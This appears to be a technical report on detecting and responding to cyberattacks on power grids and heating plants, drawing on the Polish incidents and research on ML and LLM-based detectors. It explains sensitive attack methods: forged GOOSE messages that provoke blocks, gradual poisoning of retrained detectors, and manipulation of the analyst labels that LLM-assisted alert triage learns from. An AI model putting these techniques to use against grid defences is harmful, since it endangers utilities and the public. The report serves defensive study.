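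The smaller plant shows that people can respond well without knowing what has happened. The attacker had stopped the controllers and locked them with a password. At about 7:30, half an hour after the attack, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. This fix would have worked whether the cause was a contractor's mistake or an intruder, and customers never lost heat.

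Acting on the wrong explanation still caused problems. The attacker stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could perhaps have stopped the controllers again, and the resets erased logs that investigators later needed. The plant reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others that day, and its analysis took more than three months. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, described the case at a security conference in August 2026.

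Simple software could have helped here more than fast software. The attacker came in through a controller that the plant used to communicate with the grid operator over a private cellular network. On Sunday, December 21, after failing to guess the firewall's password, the attacker used the controller to scan the plant's network for industrial equipment. A rule that flagged any connection outside the controller's normal ones would very likely have caught the scan, and someone who read the alert on Monday morning would still have had a week to respond. CERT Polska now recommends this kind of monitoring.

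The attack on the wind and solar farms was at least partly automated, moving through devices in the order of their network addresses. CERT Polska doesn't mention any person or program intervening. Luck limited the damage, because some operator computers had passwords the attacker didn't know, and when the attack failed on one device, it skipped the rest in that part of the network. The farms continued to generate electricity. According to CERT Polska, losing all of them would not have destabilized the Polish grid that day, but a minister quoted by The Record said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout.

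### Whether AI gives attackers more speed

AI played a small part in the Polish attacks. The attacker used a second destructive program at a manufacturing company, and CERT Polska believes an LLM probably wrote the part that overwrites files. In practice, its method was much slower than overwriting each file completely, although it looks as if it should be faster.

More recent tests suggest that models have improved. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the models made 2,520 attempts to assemble a complete plan from information about a target. Three models succeeded in about 90 percent of their attempts, and several others in fewer than a third.

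These were plans, so the result is weak evidence of how often an attack would work against a defended network. Frenos didn't name the models, so readers can't check its numbers. It also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI-powered simulated attacks that help industrial companies find their weaknesses.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which sells no such product, ran agents through a 32-step attack on a simulated company and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that agents got further when given more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, describes an official US warning about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. The scripts pose as legitimate monitoring tools, which makes triage harder for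 both people and software. The equipment that the attacker disabled at the smaller Polish plant was from the same Siemens family.

AI attacks may not always be fast. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that AI could map a network slowly and quietly, without a human attacker's time constraints. A utility may therefore face some intrusions that take minutes and others that are slower and quieter than anything a human team would attempt. Automatic action helps mainly against the fast intrusions.

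### When the block does the damage

The most dangerous mistake is to block a healthy relay's GOOSE messages, because one of them may be the trip signal for a real short circuit. Backup protection elsewhere usually clears the fault a few tenths of a second later, but it often does so by disconnecting a larger part of the grid. The line also heats up more in that time. Heating rises with the square of the current, so a fault current 20 times the normal level heats the line 400 times as fast, and if the fault lasts 0.4 seconds instead of 0.08, the line absorbs five times as much heat. A wrong block would usually cause a larger outage and more damage, and it could cause a disaster if the backup depends on the same blocked messages.

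Other automatic actions are less dangerous:

| Automatic action | Harm if the alarm was false |
|---|---|
| Stop a program on an office computer | Someone loses some work and restarts it |
| Refuse a remote login | An engineer has to phone or drive to the site |
| Cut the link between a substation and the control center | Operators can't see or command the substation, though its relays still work |
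| Drop a relay's messages | A real short circuit may not trip the nearest breaker |

Cutting the link is more tolerable if staff can run the equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine. But Zorz reports that only 15 percent of practitioners in the 2026 SANS survey said their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent didn't know. A utility should find out how long its own processes could run this way before it lets software cut such links.

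By a simple estimate, mistakenly blocking a relay's messages for a short time costs very little. If a line has two faults a year and a wrong block lasts 10 minutes, the chance that a fault occurs during the block is about 1 in 26,000. If a failed trip costs a million dollars, the expected cost of the block is about $38.

That calculation assumes that false alarms and faults are unrelated, and they probably aren't. A short circuit produces a burst of messages with new state numbers and rapid repeats, which a badly tuned detector would flag as unusual. The checks that Zaboli and colleagues printed would raise an alarm at every breaker operation if a program applied them literally. A detector that blocked messages on those grounds would suppress the trip it had just detected. Even if faults caused only 1 percent of the false alarms, the expected cost of a wrong block would rise from $38 to about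 $10,000.

An attacker could also trick the detector into blocking a healthy relay. GOOSE messages usually carry no proof of origin, so an intruder on the substation network can send one under the relay's address with an absurd sequence number. If the detector correctly flags the message but then drops everything from that address, it also blocks the real relay's messages. The attacker can wait for a storm, when the relay is more likely to be needed, or repeat the attack on other relays. Blocking the physical network port that the forged message came through would be safer, but an intruder who has taken over a device the substation needs could still get that device blocked by sending forged messages from it.

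### When to act without waiting

The incidents make it possible to say more about the formula given earlier, which sets the harm of a wrong action against the harm of waiting. Let p be the probability that the alarm is a real attack which the proposed action would stop, Cw the cost of a wrong block, and Cd the added damage from waiting for a person. The detector should then act at once if

p > Cw / (Cw + Cd).

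Suppose waiting would add 20 units of damage. If a wrong block does 1 unit of damage, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05, so the detector should act even though it will usually be wrong. If a wrong block does 50 units, the threshold rises to 50/70, or about 0.71.

The words "which the proposed action would stop" matter because of provoked blocks, in which an intruder forges a message to get a relay cut off. The block is a mistake even though the alarm is real. Even when a detector puts the probability of an attack at 99 percent, p for a particular action may be much lower.

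In terms of odds, an automatic action is justified only if p/(1 − p) exceeds Cw/Cd. A single alert from the GOOSE detector discussed earlier, with odds of about 34 in a million when attacks are rare, would justify a block only if waiting cost some 29,000 times as much as a wrong block. Few actions on a substation network meet that condition. The alert from the canary files, by contrast, had a high probability of attack and a low cost of error.

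The damage from waiting depends on the attacker's speed. Suppose a network scan triggers an alert, an attack would cause a loss of 100 units, and an analyst needs an hour to respond. If the attacker will strike at a random time in the next 11 days, the chance of a strike within that hour is 1 in 264, so the expected loss from waiting, Cd, is about 0.4. If a wrong block causes a loss of 1 unit, the detector should act alone only when p is above 0.73. If the attacker needs 16 minutes, the analyst is always too late, Cd is 100, and the threshold falls to 0.01. The case for automatic action against early warning signs therefore depends heavily on whether attacks as fast as Booz Allen's become common.

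Waiting for a person to review a trip message has the same effect as letting it through, because the breaker will open long before anyone looks. Cd is then the full harm of a false trip, which is often just an unnecessary outage on one line. Cw includes the harm of leaving a real short circuit connected, which is usually worse. On most lines the threshold would therefore be high, and few detectors could reach it from the message traffic alone. This gives utilities good reason to let suspicious trip messages through and investigate afterwards, unless an independent measurement shows that the line is healthy.

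Analysts' own mistakes also lower the threshold for automatic action. Suppose analysts miss 17 percent of attacks and wrongly confirm 10 percent of harmless events, as in Moosmann and colleagues' small study, and a missed attack costs 100 units. In the example where a wrong block costs 50 units, the threshold then falls from 0.71 to about 0.57. Human error affects the threshold much less in this example than the cost of a wrong block does.

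The thresholds change a lot when the guesses about these costs change. A utility can avoid some of this uncertainty by having the detector take actions that do less harm when they are wrong. At the smaller Polish plant, for instance, software could have refused new connections from the cellular controller to the plant's equipment while leaving its normal link to the grid operator alone. After a false alarm, an engineer would only have had to make a phone call, so the software could have acted on fairly weak evidence. Utilities can also limit the harm by letting staff cancel an action or by preparing a fallback mode, provided that someone notices the mistake in time.

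## Attacks that no one has seen before

An event can be unfamiliar to a detector in three ways. An intruder may try a new attack on a substation whose normal traffic the detector has processed for years. A well-known attack may arrive at a substation where nobody has trained the detector. Or the event may be harmless, as when a storm forces operators to reroute power or a crew connects a new wind farm. New attacks lead to misses, new harmless behavior leads to false alarms, and a new site can produce both. The main kinds of detector have different weak points:

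| Detector | New attack | New site | New harmless behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Miss attacks that obey the rules | Work if both sites follow the standard | Raise false alarms if the rules omit a legitimate case |
| Model trained on labeled attacks | Misses attacks unlike its examples | May rely on details of the old site | Hard to predict |
| Model trained on normal traffic | Catches attacks that look abnormal | May flag the new site's normal traffic | Raises false alarms |
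| Physical check | Catches readings that break physical laws | Needs a new network map | Stays quiet if the map is current |
| Large language model | Depends on general knowledge and the prompt | Needs little local data | Depends on whether the prompt mentions the event |

### Leaving attacks out of the training

Researchers can simulate a new attack by leaving one type of attack out of a detector's training data and then testing the detector on it. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) did this with traffic from a small gas pipeline system built for security research. The data contain 35 types of attack in seven categories. Without training examples of malicious parameter commands, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) detected 2.2 percent of them, down from 97.8 percent. A recurrent neural network trained without malicious commands that change the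 state of the equipment detected 6.3 percent of them, down from 90.3 percent.

Detection barely fell for one category, messages with malicious function codes, which are the numbers that tell a device what to do. The random forest and the recurrent network still caught almost all of these messages, probably because normal traffic never used those codes. Three attacks that reported random pressures show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Two sent absurd values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors caught them without examples. The third sent mostly plausible values, such as 7.52, and detection dropped sharply without examples. Kus and colleagues concluded that these models had mostly learned signatures of known attacks.

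That study is four years old and concerns a pipeline, but newer tests on substation traffic show a similar pattern. Manzoor, Khattar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning*, used the same simulated GOOSE and SV data as Moore. They trained detectors on five attacks and withheld four others. These are some of the detection rates on the withheld attacks, in percent:

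| Detector | Flood of messages | Faked fault | Faked normal state | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Random forest | 100 | 85.9 | 0.8 | 99.3 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Deep neural network | 0 | 2.5 | 96.8 | 0.7 |
| Their transformer, first attack message | 100 | 100 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Their transformer, after more attack messages | 100 | 100 | 94.9 | 95.6 |

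The decision tree averages 75 percent over the four attacks, but it missed one of them completely. That attack imitates a normal state, so it should look the least abnormal of the four.

The transformer, a small GPT-2 model trained on network data, uses the same architecture as LLMs. It receives the ten previous messages, each with predictions from several simpler classifiers, and classifies the eleventh. It becomes more accurate without retraining as attack messages build up among those ten. Manzoor and colleagues blended the known attacks into hundreds of artificial ones to give the model more varied examples. The model raised no false alarms on the normal test data.

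The result is promising but probably overstates performance on new attacks. The team picked the training mix that gave the highest detection accuracy during testing, so the withheld attacks seem to have influenced the design. A simpler option, also in the table, is to flag any message that either the decision tree or the deep neural network flags. This would have caught at least 96.8 percent of every withheld attack, with false alarms on about 0.1 percent of normal messages, but nobody could have known beforehand that the two would complement each other so well. The first-message figures matter most on a substation network because a single forged trip message can open a breaker.

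Every attack is new to a model trained only on normal traffic, so researchers can test it on unseen attacks without withholding any from the training data. Moore tested three recurrent autoencoders trained this way, and they detected between 80 and 87 percent of the message sequences that contained an attack. However, Moore used labeled attacks to set the alarm thresholds, which helped somewhat.

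Such models also handle some attacks better than others. In *Power Interpretable Causal ODE Networks*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on a simulated grid against what they call step and poisoning attacks. One detector's F1 score was 0.91 on step attacks and 0.10 on poisoning attacks. The team's own model, which learns how voltages at different places influence one another, did best, but its score still fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

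### Checking readings against the network

A physical check needs no examples of attacks, because the readings from a real grid have to fit together. In the simplified linear model of a grid, the power on a line equals the difference in voltage angle between its ends, divided by a property of the line called reactance. Around any closed loop of lines the angle differences cancel out, so

x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + xₖfₖ = 0,

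where x is each line's reactance and f is its power flow, counted as negative if it runs against the direction of the loop. Take three lines with reactances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 and flows of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.4. The sum is 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0. If an attacker changes the first reading to 0.3, the sum becomes 0.01, which is evidence of a false reading if sensor noise can't explain it.

In *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this principle. It needs a map showing which lines form loops, but not the lines' reactances, because it works out the weights from past readings. They tested it against four attacks that learn from recorded measurements how to forge readings that fit. The F1 scores below are ranges across the four attacks, on a scale of 0 to 100. The grids are standard test cases named by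 their number of buses, the points where lines meet.

| Grid | Loop check | Same idea without the map | Standard residual test | LSTM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 44–50 | 30–32 | 28–38 | 34–56 | 15–17 |
| 30 buses | 92–96 | 57–60 | 20–50 | 58–60 | 14–15 |
| 57 buses | 98.5–99 | 72–76 | 16–19 | 44–56 | 16–18 |
| 118 buses | 99.5–100 | 94–99 | 66–75 | 52–56 | 16–17 |

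The loop check beat both learned detectors, the LSTM and the isolation forest, by a wide margin on the three larger grids. It did poorly on the smallest grid, where the LSTM beat it on two of the four attacks. The version without the map, which estimates the physical relationships from the readings alone, nearly matched the loop check on the largest grid. Much of the loop check's advantage there therefore comes from using physical relationships rather than from having the map.

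Li and colleagues designed one of the four attacks themselves, and its printed formula has a problem. It adds false values in exactly the direction that is inconsistent with the grid's equations, which would enlarge the residuals that the standard test checks and leave the operator's estimate of the grid unchanged. The other three attacks came from earlier papers, and the loop check scored about as well on those, so they are the safer evidence.

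The check also has limits that better data won't remove. Many local distribution grids have no closed loops in normal operation, so the check can't be used there. An attacker who knows the grid well enough to add false values of the form Hc, as described earlier, also keeps every loop sum at zero. The loop check therefore catches only imperfect forgeries, but those may well be the only kind a real intruder could make.

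Past estimates of the grid's state can help against perfect attacks. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines current readings with past estimates, giving more weight to times when the grid was arranged in a similar way. On simulated grids, this cut the error in the estimated state by over 70 percent during such attacks. After a severe storm, there may be no similar past to draw on, and the method might then pull a correct but unusual estimate towards normal.

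### A language model reading Modbus

LLMs might recognize a new attack from general knowledge, as Zaboli and colleagues hoped. Kong, Youssef and colleagues tested a related idea on Modbus, a simple, widely used protocol for reading and changing values in industrial devices (*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, 2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a prompt and a few examples, without training it on the task.

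Software first reduced each message to six facts: its direction, function code, device number, approximate length, approximate time since the last message, and whether it reported an error. The prompt explained these facts and gave some principles, such as that reading a value is usually normal, while an unrequested command to change something is suspicious. The model then labeled the message "normal" or "critical". In a second step, when it could no longer change the label, the model listed the facts behind its decision.

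On two public datasets it reached about 98 percent accuracy:

| Dataset and detector | Accuracy | Critical messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| LeMay (2016), GPT-4o | 98.2 percent | 100 percent |
| LeMay (2016), LightGBM | 99.9 percent | 100 percent |
| CIC Modbus (2023), GPT-4o | 98.4 percent | 96.3 percent |
| CIC Modbus (2023), LightGBM | 97.6 percent | 88.2 percent |

The team trained LightGBM, a conventional model built from decision trees, on labeled messages. On the LeMay data, the published scores imply that GPT-4o flagged about 4 percent of harmless messages and LightGBM under 0.2 percent. GPT-4o's lead on the newer dataset is doubtful because the two models were supposedly tested on the same set of messages, but their scores don't fit the same set. GPT-4o's scores fit a set in which about 41 percent of messages were critical, while LightGBM's fit one with about 20 percent.

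Kong and colleagues didn't withhold any type of attack, and the prompt included examples of critical messages, so the study can't show how GPT-4o handles new attacks. It does suggest that a general model can get close to one trained for the task with very little preparation, which would help a utility with no labeled attacks of its own. Newer models would probably do better.

The system only passes suspicious traffic to people. It sends no commands, blocks nothing and isn't meant to make the final decision. Its list of reasons is for the person who reviews the alert. Removing the listed facts changed 95 percent of the "critical" verdicts, so those facts usually did affect the outcome. The model was worse at naming a single change that would reverse its verdict, succeeding 23 percent of the time. An analyst could still use the list to see what to investigate.

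### A familiar attack at another site

Moore also tested five detectors trained on one simulated substation on data from a different testbed, without retraining them. The random forest's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.14. The recurrent models' scores fell from around 0.87 to between 0.20 and 0.26, and Moore concluded that recurrent models transfer better.

A simpler explanation that fits the scores is that all five detectors flagged everything. A detector that flags everything has an F1 score of 2b/(1 + b), where b is the share of events that are attacks. The random forest and the plain autoencoder classify single messages, and both scored exactly 0.1414, which fits an attack share of 7.6 percent. Two recurrent models classify groups of ten messages, and both scored exactly 0.2568, which fits 14.7 percent. The last model classifies groups of five, and its score fits 11.0 percent. A group counts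 as an attack if any message in it is one, so larger groups contain attacks more often. The recurrent models' apparent advantage probably comes from grouping the messages.

Missing data may have caused the failure. The second testbed lacked up to 8 of the 21 values that some detectors expected, and Moore filled the gaps with zeros, which could make every message look abnormal. Moore expects using a little local traffic to reset the thresholds would recover much of the lost performance, but did not test this.

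*Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* describes a detector that transferred much better. It was trained on normal traffic from a working high-voltage substation run by Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator. On recordings from a laboratory substation with 18 devices, it detected over 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged less than 5 percent of the traffic. The attacks suppressed messages, altered their contents or flooded the network.

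The detector's inputs probably explain much of this success. It measures how message counters and timing change within a few seconds or less, and the standard fixes many of those patterns for every substation. Less of what a model learns from one site's voltages applies at other sites. Even so, if the detector judged each device once a second, a false alarm rate of 5 percent would mean 4,320 false alarms per device per day.

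### Harmless events the detector has never met

The recordings from the Spanish substation contained no switching. This is typical of quiet operation, but it means the recordings leave out the moments when traffic changes most. According to Manzoor and colleagues, a device may go from sending one GOOSE message every two seconds to 250 a second during a fault. A detector trained on quiet traffic could mistake that for a flooding attack.

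The best test of this problem comes from *Sherlock* (Wagner, Bader and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from a grid simulator validated against a physical grid. It mixes attacks with ordinary maintenance and switching. The researchers trained five detectors on attack-free data from the smallest of three grids. In testing, two of them raised a continuous alarm most of the time, and the other three did only moderately well. Some switching operations changed the power on a line so much, and for so long, that attacks were hard to pick out.

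The researchers then removed the measurements that switching and maintenance had affected most, and got these results:

| Detector | Attacks found, of 18 | False alarms | Caused by harmless grid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Invariant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| SIMPLE | 16 | 33 | 33 |
| GeCo | 15 | 94 | 30 |

The two useless detectors had the fewest false alarms because an alarm that never stops counts as one. SIMPLE found the most attacks, but harmless grid events caused all of its false alarms, even after the filtering. The test covered 12 hours of network traffic, so 33 false alarms is nearly three an hour.

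Wagner and colleagues point out that a utility couldn't filter its data this way, because a grid change may eventually affect any measurement. More training data would help only up to a point, since weather, seasons, repairs and new equipment keep producing valid arrangements that no earlier recording contains. The researchers see their filtered results as a hint of what a detector could do if it also had the maintenance schedule.

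Physical checks should work better during a storm, because the laws of electricity still hold, but they depend on an accurate map. Suppose a crew opens the third line in the loop described above and nobody updates the map. The flow on that line drops to zero while the angle difference between its ends remains, so the loop no longer adds up and the check raises a false alarm. An LLM with a prompt like Kong's has a similar problem, because storm switching consists largely of the commands it has been told to treat as suspicious. An operator could add a sentence about the storm to the prompt, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

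### What people can add

Control-room staff often know about planned work that a detector doesn't. Suppose the maintenance schedule lists 95 percent of the harmless events that look odd, while an attack coincides with a listed job only 5 percent of the time. If an odd event isn't on the schedule, the odds that it is an attack rise by a factor of 19 (0.95/0.05). These numbers are made up, but if the real ones are similar, a schedule could be almost as useful as a good detector. A program could use the schedule too, if the utility kept it current and machine-readable.

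A phone call to the site is most valuable when the control center's readings are false. In one attack in the *Sherlock* data, the intruder gradually lowers a generator's output while sending the control center readings that continue the earlier trend. An operator would see little wrong in that generator's readings. Someone at the generator could spot the discrepancy in a minute, but the operator would first need a reason to call.

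People can also reason about motive. If three breakers open at different substations, separate detectors may treat them as three small faults, while an operator may realize that together they cut off a hospital. The operator doesn't need an earlier example of the attack to see this. Reasoning about motive is less useful against early steps that do no visible harm, such as a network scan. It can also mislead staff who think their plant is too small to attract an attacker.

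There is little good evidence on how well grid operators do any of this when an attack is unfamiliar. The tests described above withheld attacks only from software, and the earlier studies of analysts took place outside grid control rooms.

The Ukrainian and Polish incidents are the closest available evidence of how often people catch new attacks, but they are weak evidence. Staff at the smaller Polish plant repaired the damage without recognizing the attack, but a handful of cases is too few to estimate a miss rate. The public record is also biased, because it leaves out attacks that nobody notices and may leave out those that operators stop early.

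Utilities could get better evidence from the simulators they use to train operators. They could brief only half the operators on a type of attack, then insert that attack into a simulated shift that also includes a storm and planned maintenance. The difference between the two groups' results would measure how much people depend on having seen an attack before, as withholding attack categories did for Kus's detectors.

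## Learning over time

An unchanged detector can become less accurate as the network around it changes. Suppose a power line normally carries about 50 megawatts towards a town, and a detector trained on last year's readings raises an alarm whenever the flow leaves the range of 35 to 65. Then a 30-megawatt solar farm opens near the town. At noon on a sunny day the flow drops to about 20 megawatts, and the detector raises an alarm on every reading for hours. The farm also adds an RTU with an unfamiliar address, and devices that report changes in value send a burst of messages each time a cloud passes.

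This is drift, and smaller changes than a solar farm can cause it. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) warns that even subtle shifts in harmless traffic often cause a sharp increase in false positives. Widening the detector's range to 15–65 megawatts would stop the alarms, but an intruder could then report a flow of 20 megawatts at midnight without setting one off. Giving the detector the farm's output as an extra input would be a better fix.

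Some detectors handle change better than others. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) tested detectors on simulated grids whose layout had changed since training. On a 14-bus grid, models trained on raw measurements or individual residuals failed on the new layout. A rule based on the residuals' overall energy kept an average F1 score above 0.98 on four test grids.

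### Repairing a detector

The first step is to notice the problem. Staff soon notice extra false alarms, but extra misses produce no alerts. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a triage system for a large company's security alerts that is updated when its accuracy drops significantly or when a sample of the alerts it has closed includes even one missed threat. The second trigger can be slow. If one closed alert in 10,000 hides an attack and analysts check 100 a day, they will need 100 days on average to find the first one.

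Engineers then have to collect data from the changed network. A month of readings from July is of little use for predicting how a solar farm behaves in December, but if engineers wait for a full year of data, the old detector stays in use. Until it is replaced, staff either tolerate the false alarms or mute them. Muting them is risky because wind and solar farms were among the targets in Poland.

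Training data must also be labeled. For a model that learns only from normal traffic, this means someone must confirm that no intruder was active while the data were collected. At the larger Polish plant, suspicious activity began seven to nine months before the attack, so a detector trained on that summer's logs might have learned to treat the intruder's logins as normal.

Engineers can retrain from scratch or adjust the existing model, which are among the options listed in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026). Adjusting is quicker, but the model may lose what it had learned about older attacks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Engineers should therefore test both the old and new models on a set that includes old attacks as well as the new harmless traffic.

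CISA and its partners advise owners to test AI on separate equipment first where possible, and to treat it like any other new OT system. A detector that only monitors traffic can run beside the old one for a few weeks with little risk, but one that blocks messages needs the same slow testing as other changes to a substation.

### Teaching the detector a false normal

Intruders can also exploit retraining. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) and *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) consider an operator who regularly retrains a detector on new sensor readings, leaving out any that raised an alarm. An intruder who wants the detector to accept a false reading can move towards it in steps small enough not to raise an alarm.

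Suppose a detector accepts any flow within 5 megawatts of last month's average, which was 50. The intruder takes over the meter and reports 54. After the monthly retraining the average is 54, so the intruder reports 58, then 62 and 66 in the following months. After four retrainings the detector accepts a false reading of 70. If the intruder could falsify only half the readings, each time reporting 4 megawatts above the latest average, the genuine readings would keep the average from rising past 54.

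Engineers can make this harder by comparing each new model with the original as well as its predecessor. The loop check described earlier would also expose the false flow, unless the intruder falsified other meters to match. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied corrupted training data in industrial detectors much less than attempts to evade a finished detector. Most of the work on corrupted data concerns repeated retraining, so it offers less evidence about an intruder who was already present when engineers collected the first training data.

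### Retraining, rewriting and briefing

A utility can also update an LLM by changing its written instructions, or update its staff by telling them what has changed. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| | Retraining a model | Changing an LLM's instructions | Briefing or training people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks to months, mostly for data and labels | Minutes to write, longer to test | Minutes for a briefing, months or years for a skill |
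| What it can break | Detection of older attacks | Verdicts on alerts that the change wasn't about | People may apply the advice too broadly or forget it |
| How to check it | Recorded attacks and harmless events | The same recordings, run several times because answers vary | Planted alerts and drills on every shift |

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows why a quick edit to an LLM's instructions still needs a full test. Their software repeatedly rewrote the instructions to match analysts' past verdicts. One run used 100 alerts about programs that might be stealing Windows passwords. Analysts had judged eight of the alerts to be threats. An edit instructing the model to trust software that met four conditions raised accuracy from 56 to 86 percent, but the model then missed two of the eight threats. After each of the next two edits, the model classified all five alerts in a small practice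 batch correctly, but its accuracy on the full 100 fell to about 21 percent. The software eventually produced instructions that let the model catch all eight threats with 91 percent accuracy.

The LLM with tuned instructions was less accurate on alerts from a later period. Its accuracy fell from 91 percent to 54 percent, averaged over three runs, because 88 percent of the harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier data. The same LLM without the tuned instructions scored 55 percent, so the tuning no longer improved accuracy. It still prevented misses, since the tuned version caught every later threat and the untuned one missed about 17 percent. In another of the four types of alert, the tuned version missed 19 percent of later threats, only slightly fewer than the untuned version's 23 percent.

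A briefing works best when one local fact resolves many alerts. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations center and built an LLM assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports. The assistant returned uncertain results for 15 alerts of one type, involving connections through a tunneling service. Analysts, who knew that students on this network often set up such tunnels, closed the alerts as harmless. One added sentence could give the assistant that fact, but it would need limits because an intruder could use the same kind of tunnel.

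### Learning from analysts' verdicts

Software can also pick up local knowledge from the decisions that analysts make anyway. The Sophos system that Turcotte and colleagues describe does this without frequent retraining. It takes as input how analysts have recently judged other alerts involving the same network address, along with the longer record for that type of alert, rather than learning that a particular address is dangerous. In the solar farm example, once analysts had judged a few alerts harmless, the scores of similar alerts would quickly fall.

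Analysts never see the alerts that the system closes, so they can't correct those decisions. An intruder could exploit how the system learns from analysts by setting off many harmless alerts of one type, waiting for analysts to dismiss them, and then attacking in a way that raises the same alert. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the alerts or labels, so their results don't cover this kind of attack.

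Analysts' time is limited, so it matters which alerts they label. A common method, uncertainty sampling, selects the alerts whose scores are closest to the boundary between closing and escalating. Labeling these alerts is more likely to change the model than labeling obvious cases. The method can't find mistakes that the model makes confidently, so analysts should also check a random sample of closed alerts.

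Analysts' wrong verdicts become training data along with the right ones. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, analysts had about five minutes per case, and one of the weakest performers explained a verdict with "action was prevented, it is OK". The analysts dismissed or skipped a real attack five times. Under Sophos's rule that uninvestigated alerts count as harmless, all five would have entered the training data as harmless. False alarms are more likely to be corrected, because investigated alerts are generally labelled after a review, so the errors that remain in the data are mostly missed attacks.

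Written records can also leave out uncertainty. In 26 of the 108 tickets that Banstola and colleagues examined, the analyst deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report. In some of those cases the analyst may have had better local knowledge, but the reports wouldn't give a model trained on them enough information to identify which. In 35 tickets the analyst used the assistant's text word for word, so a model trained on them would partly be learning from an earlier model's output. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that got worse in a similar way, by retraining on its own unverified labels.

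Old verdicts can also influence a model indirectly, through its inputs. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that one input, the category that security software had assigned to an alert, predicted analysts' verdicts almost perfectly. It scored 99.5 on ROC-AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect ranking, while the next best input scored 83. If engineers had tuned the categories using past verdicts, the model would learn the analysts' old habits from those categories. The paper recommends checking whether categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule.

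### A weaving machine and longer trials

*Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system in which people adjust a group of detectors as data arrive. Four detectors score each event. Software then combines the scores and expresses the result as readable rules. Experts can drop a detector, change its weight or edit a rule. The test data came from the electrical sensors of an industrial loom and contained about 260,000 events but only three anomalous episodes.

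After the first episode, an expert kept a rule that flagged high current combined with voltage below 85 percent of its usual level. The second episode also included high current without the voltage drop, so the expert added a rule for distorted current. Those two rules were enough to describe the third episode. This is encouraging, but it is one test of whether the rules apply to later episodes, and it involved machine faults rather than an intruder trying to avoid the rules.

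The combined system scored 99.46 on ROC-AUC, against 97.71 for the best single detector, but it reached that score before the experts edited the rules, so the score does not measure their contribution. Risca and colleagues say the edited version fluctuated less and recovered anomalies that had been hidden, but they give no score for it. The system also needed a fixed rule to suppress false alarms when the loom was idle, and a grid detector might need a similar rule for a solar farm at night.

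Longer trials have been run in offices. The six-month Sophos trial is still the largest field result, and Banstola and colleagues followed a smaller group more closely. In the last four months of their study, analysts could rewrite the assistant's instructions, and 55 of the 108 tickets used instructions written by analysts. The typical report kept 98 percent of the assistant's draft under these instructions, compared with 70 percent under the original ones. This measures how useful analysts found the drafts, not whether the verdicts were right.

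*A Stream Learning Approach for Real-Time Identification of False Data Injection Attacks* (2022) describes a detector designed to handle drift and missing labels, using data from the Central New York Power System. No published study appears to follow a detector through several years of changes at a working utility.

### What people learn and forget

Analysts gain expertise from real attacks, but they see very few. The supercomputing center discussed earlier recorded 11 successful attacks in five years, about two a year. Student analysts at Banstola and colleagues' university stay for one to two years and work 10 to 20 hours a week. At the supercomputing center's rate, their team would face two to four successful attacks in that time, and a given student might handle none.

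Analysts also take their experience with them when they leave. Two of the six analysts who used the assistant left the university's SOC during the four-month trial. Written instructions can preserve part of what they knew, such as the fact about student tunnels, but the next analyst may not know why an instruction was written or when it stopped applying.

Automation may also weaken the skills of the staff who stay. The clearest measurement comes from a 2018 study, described in Scientific American, of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Utilities could face a similar problem, since staff may need to run equipment by hand after an attack, as crews did in Ukraine.

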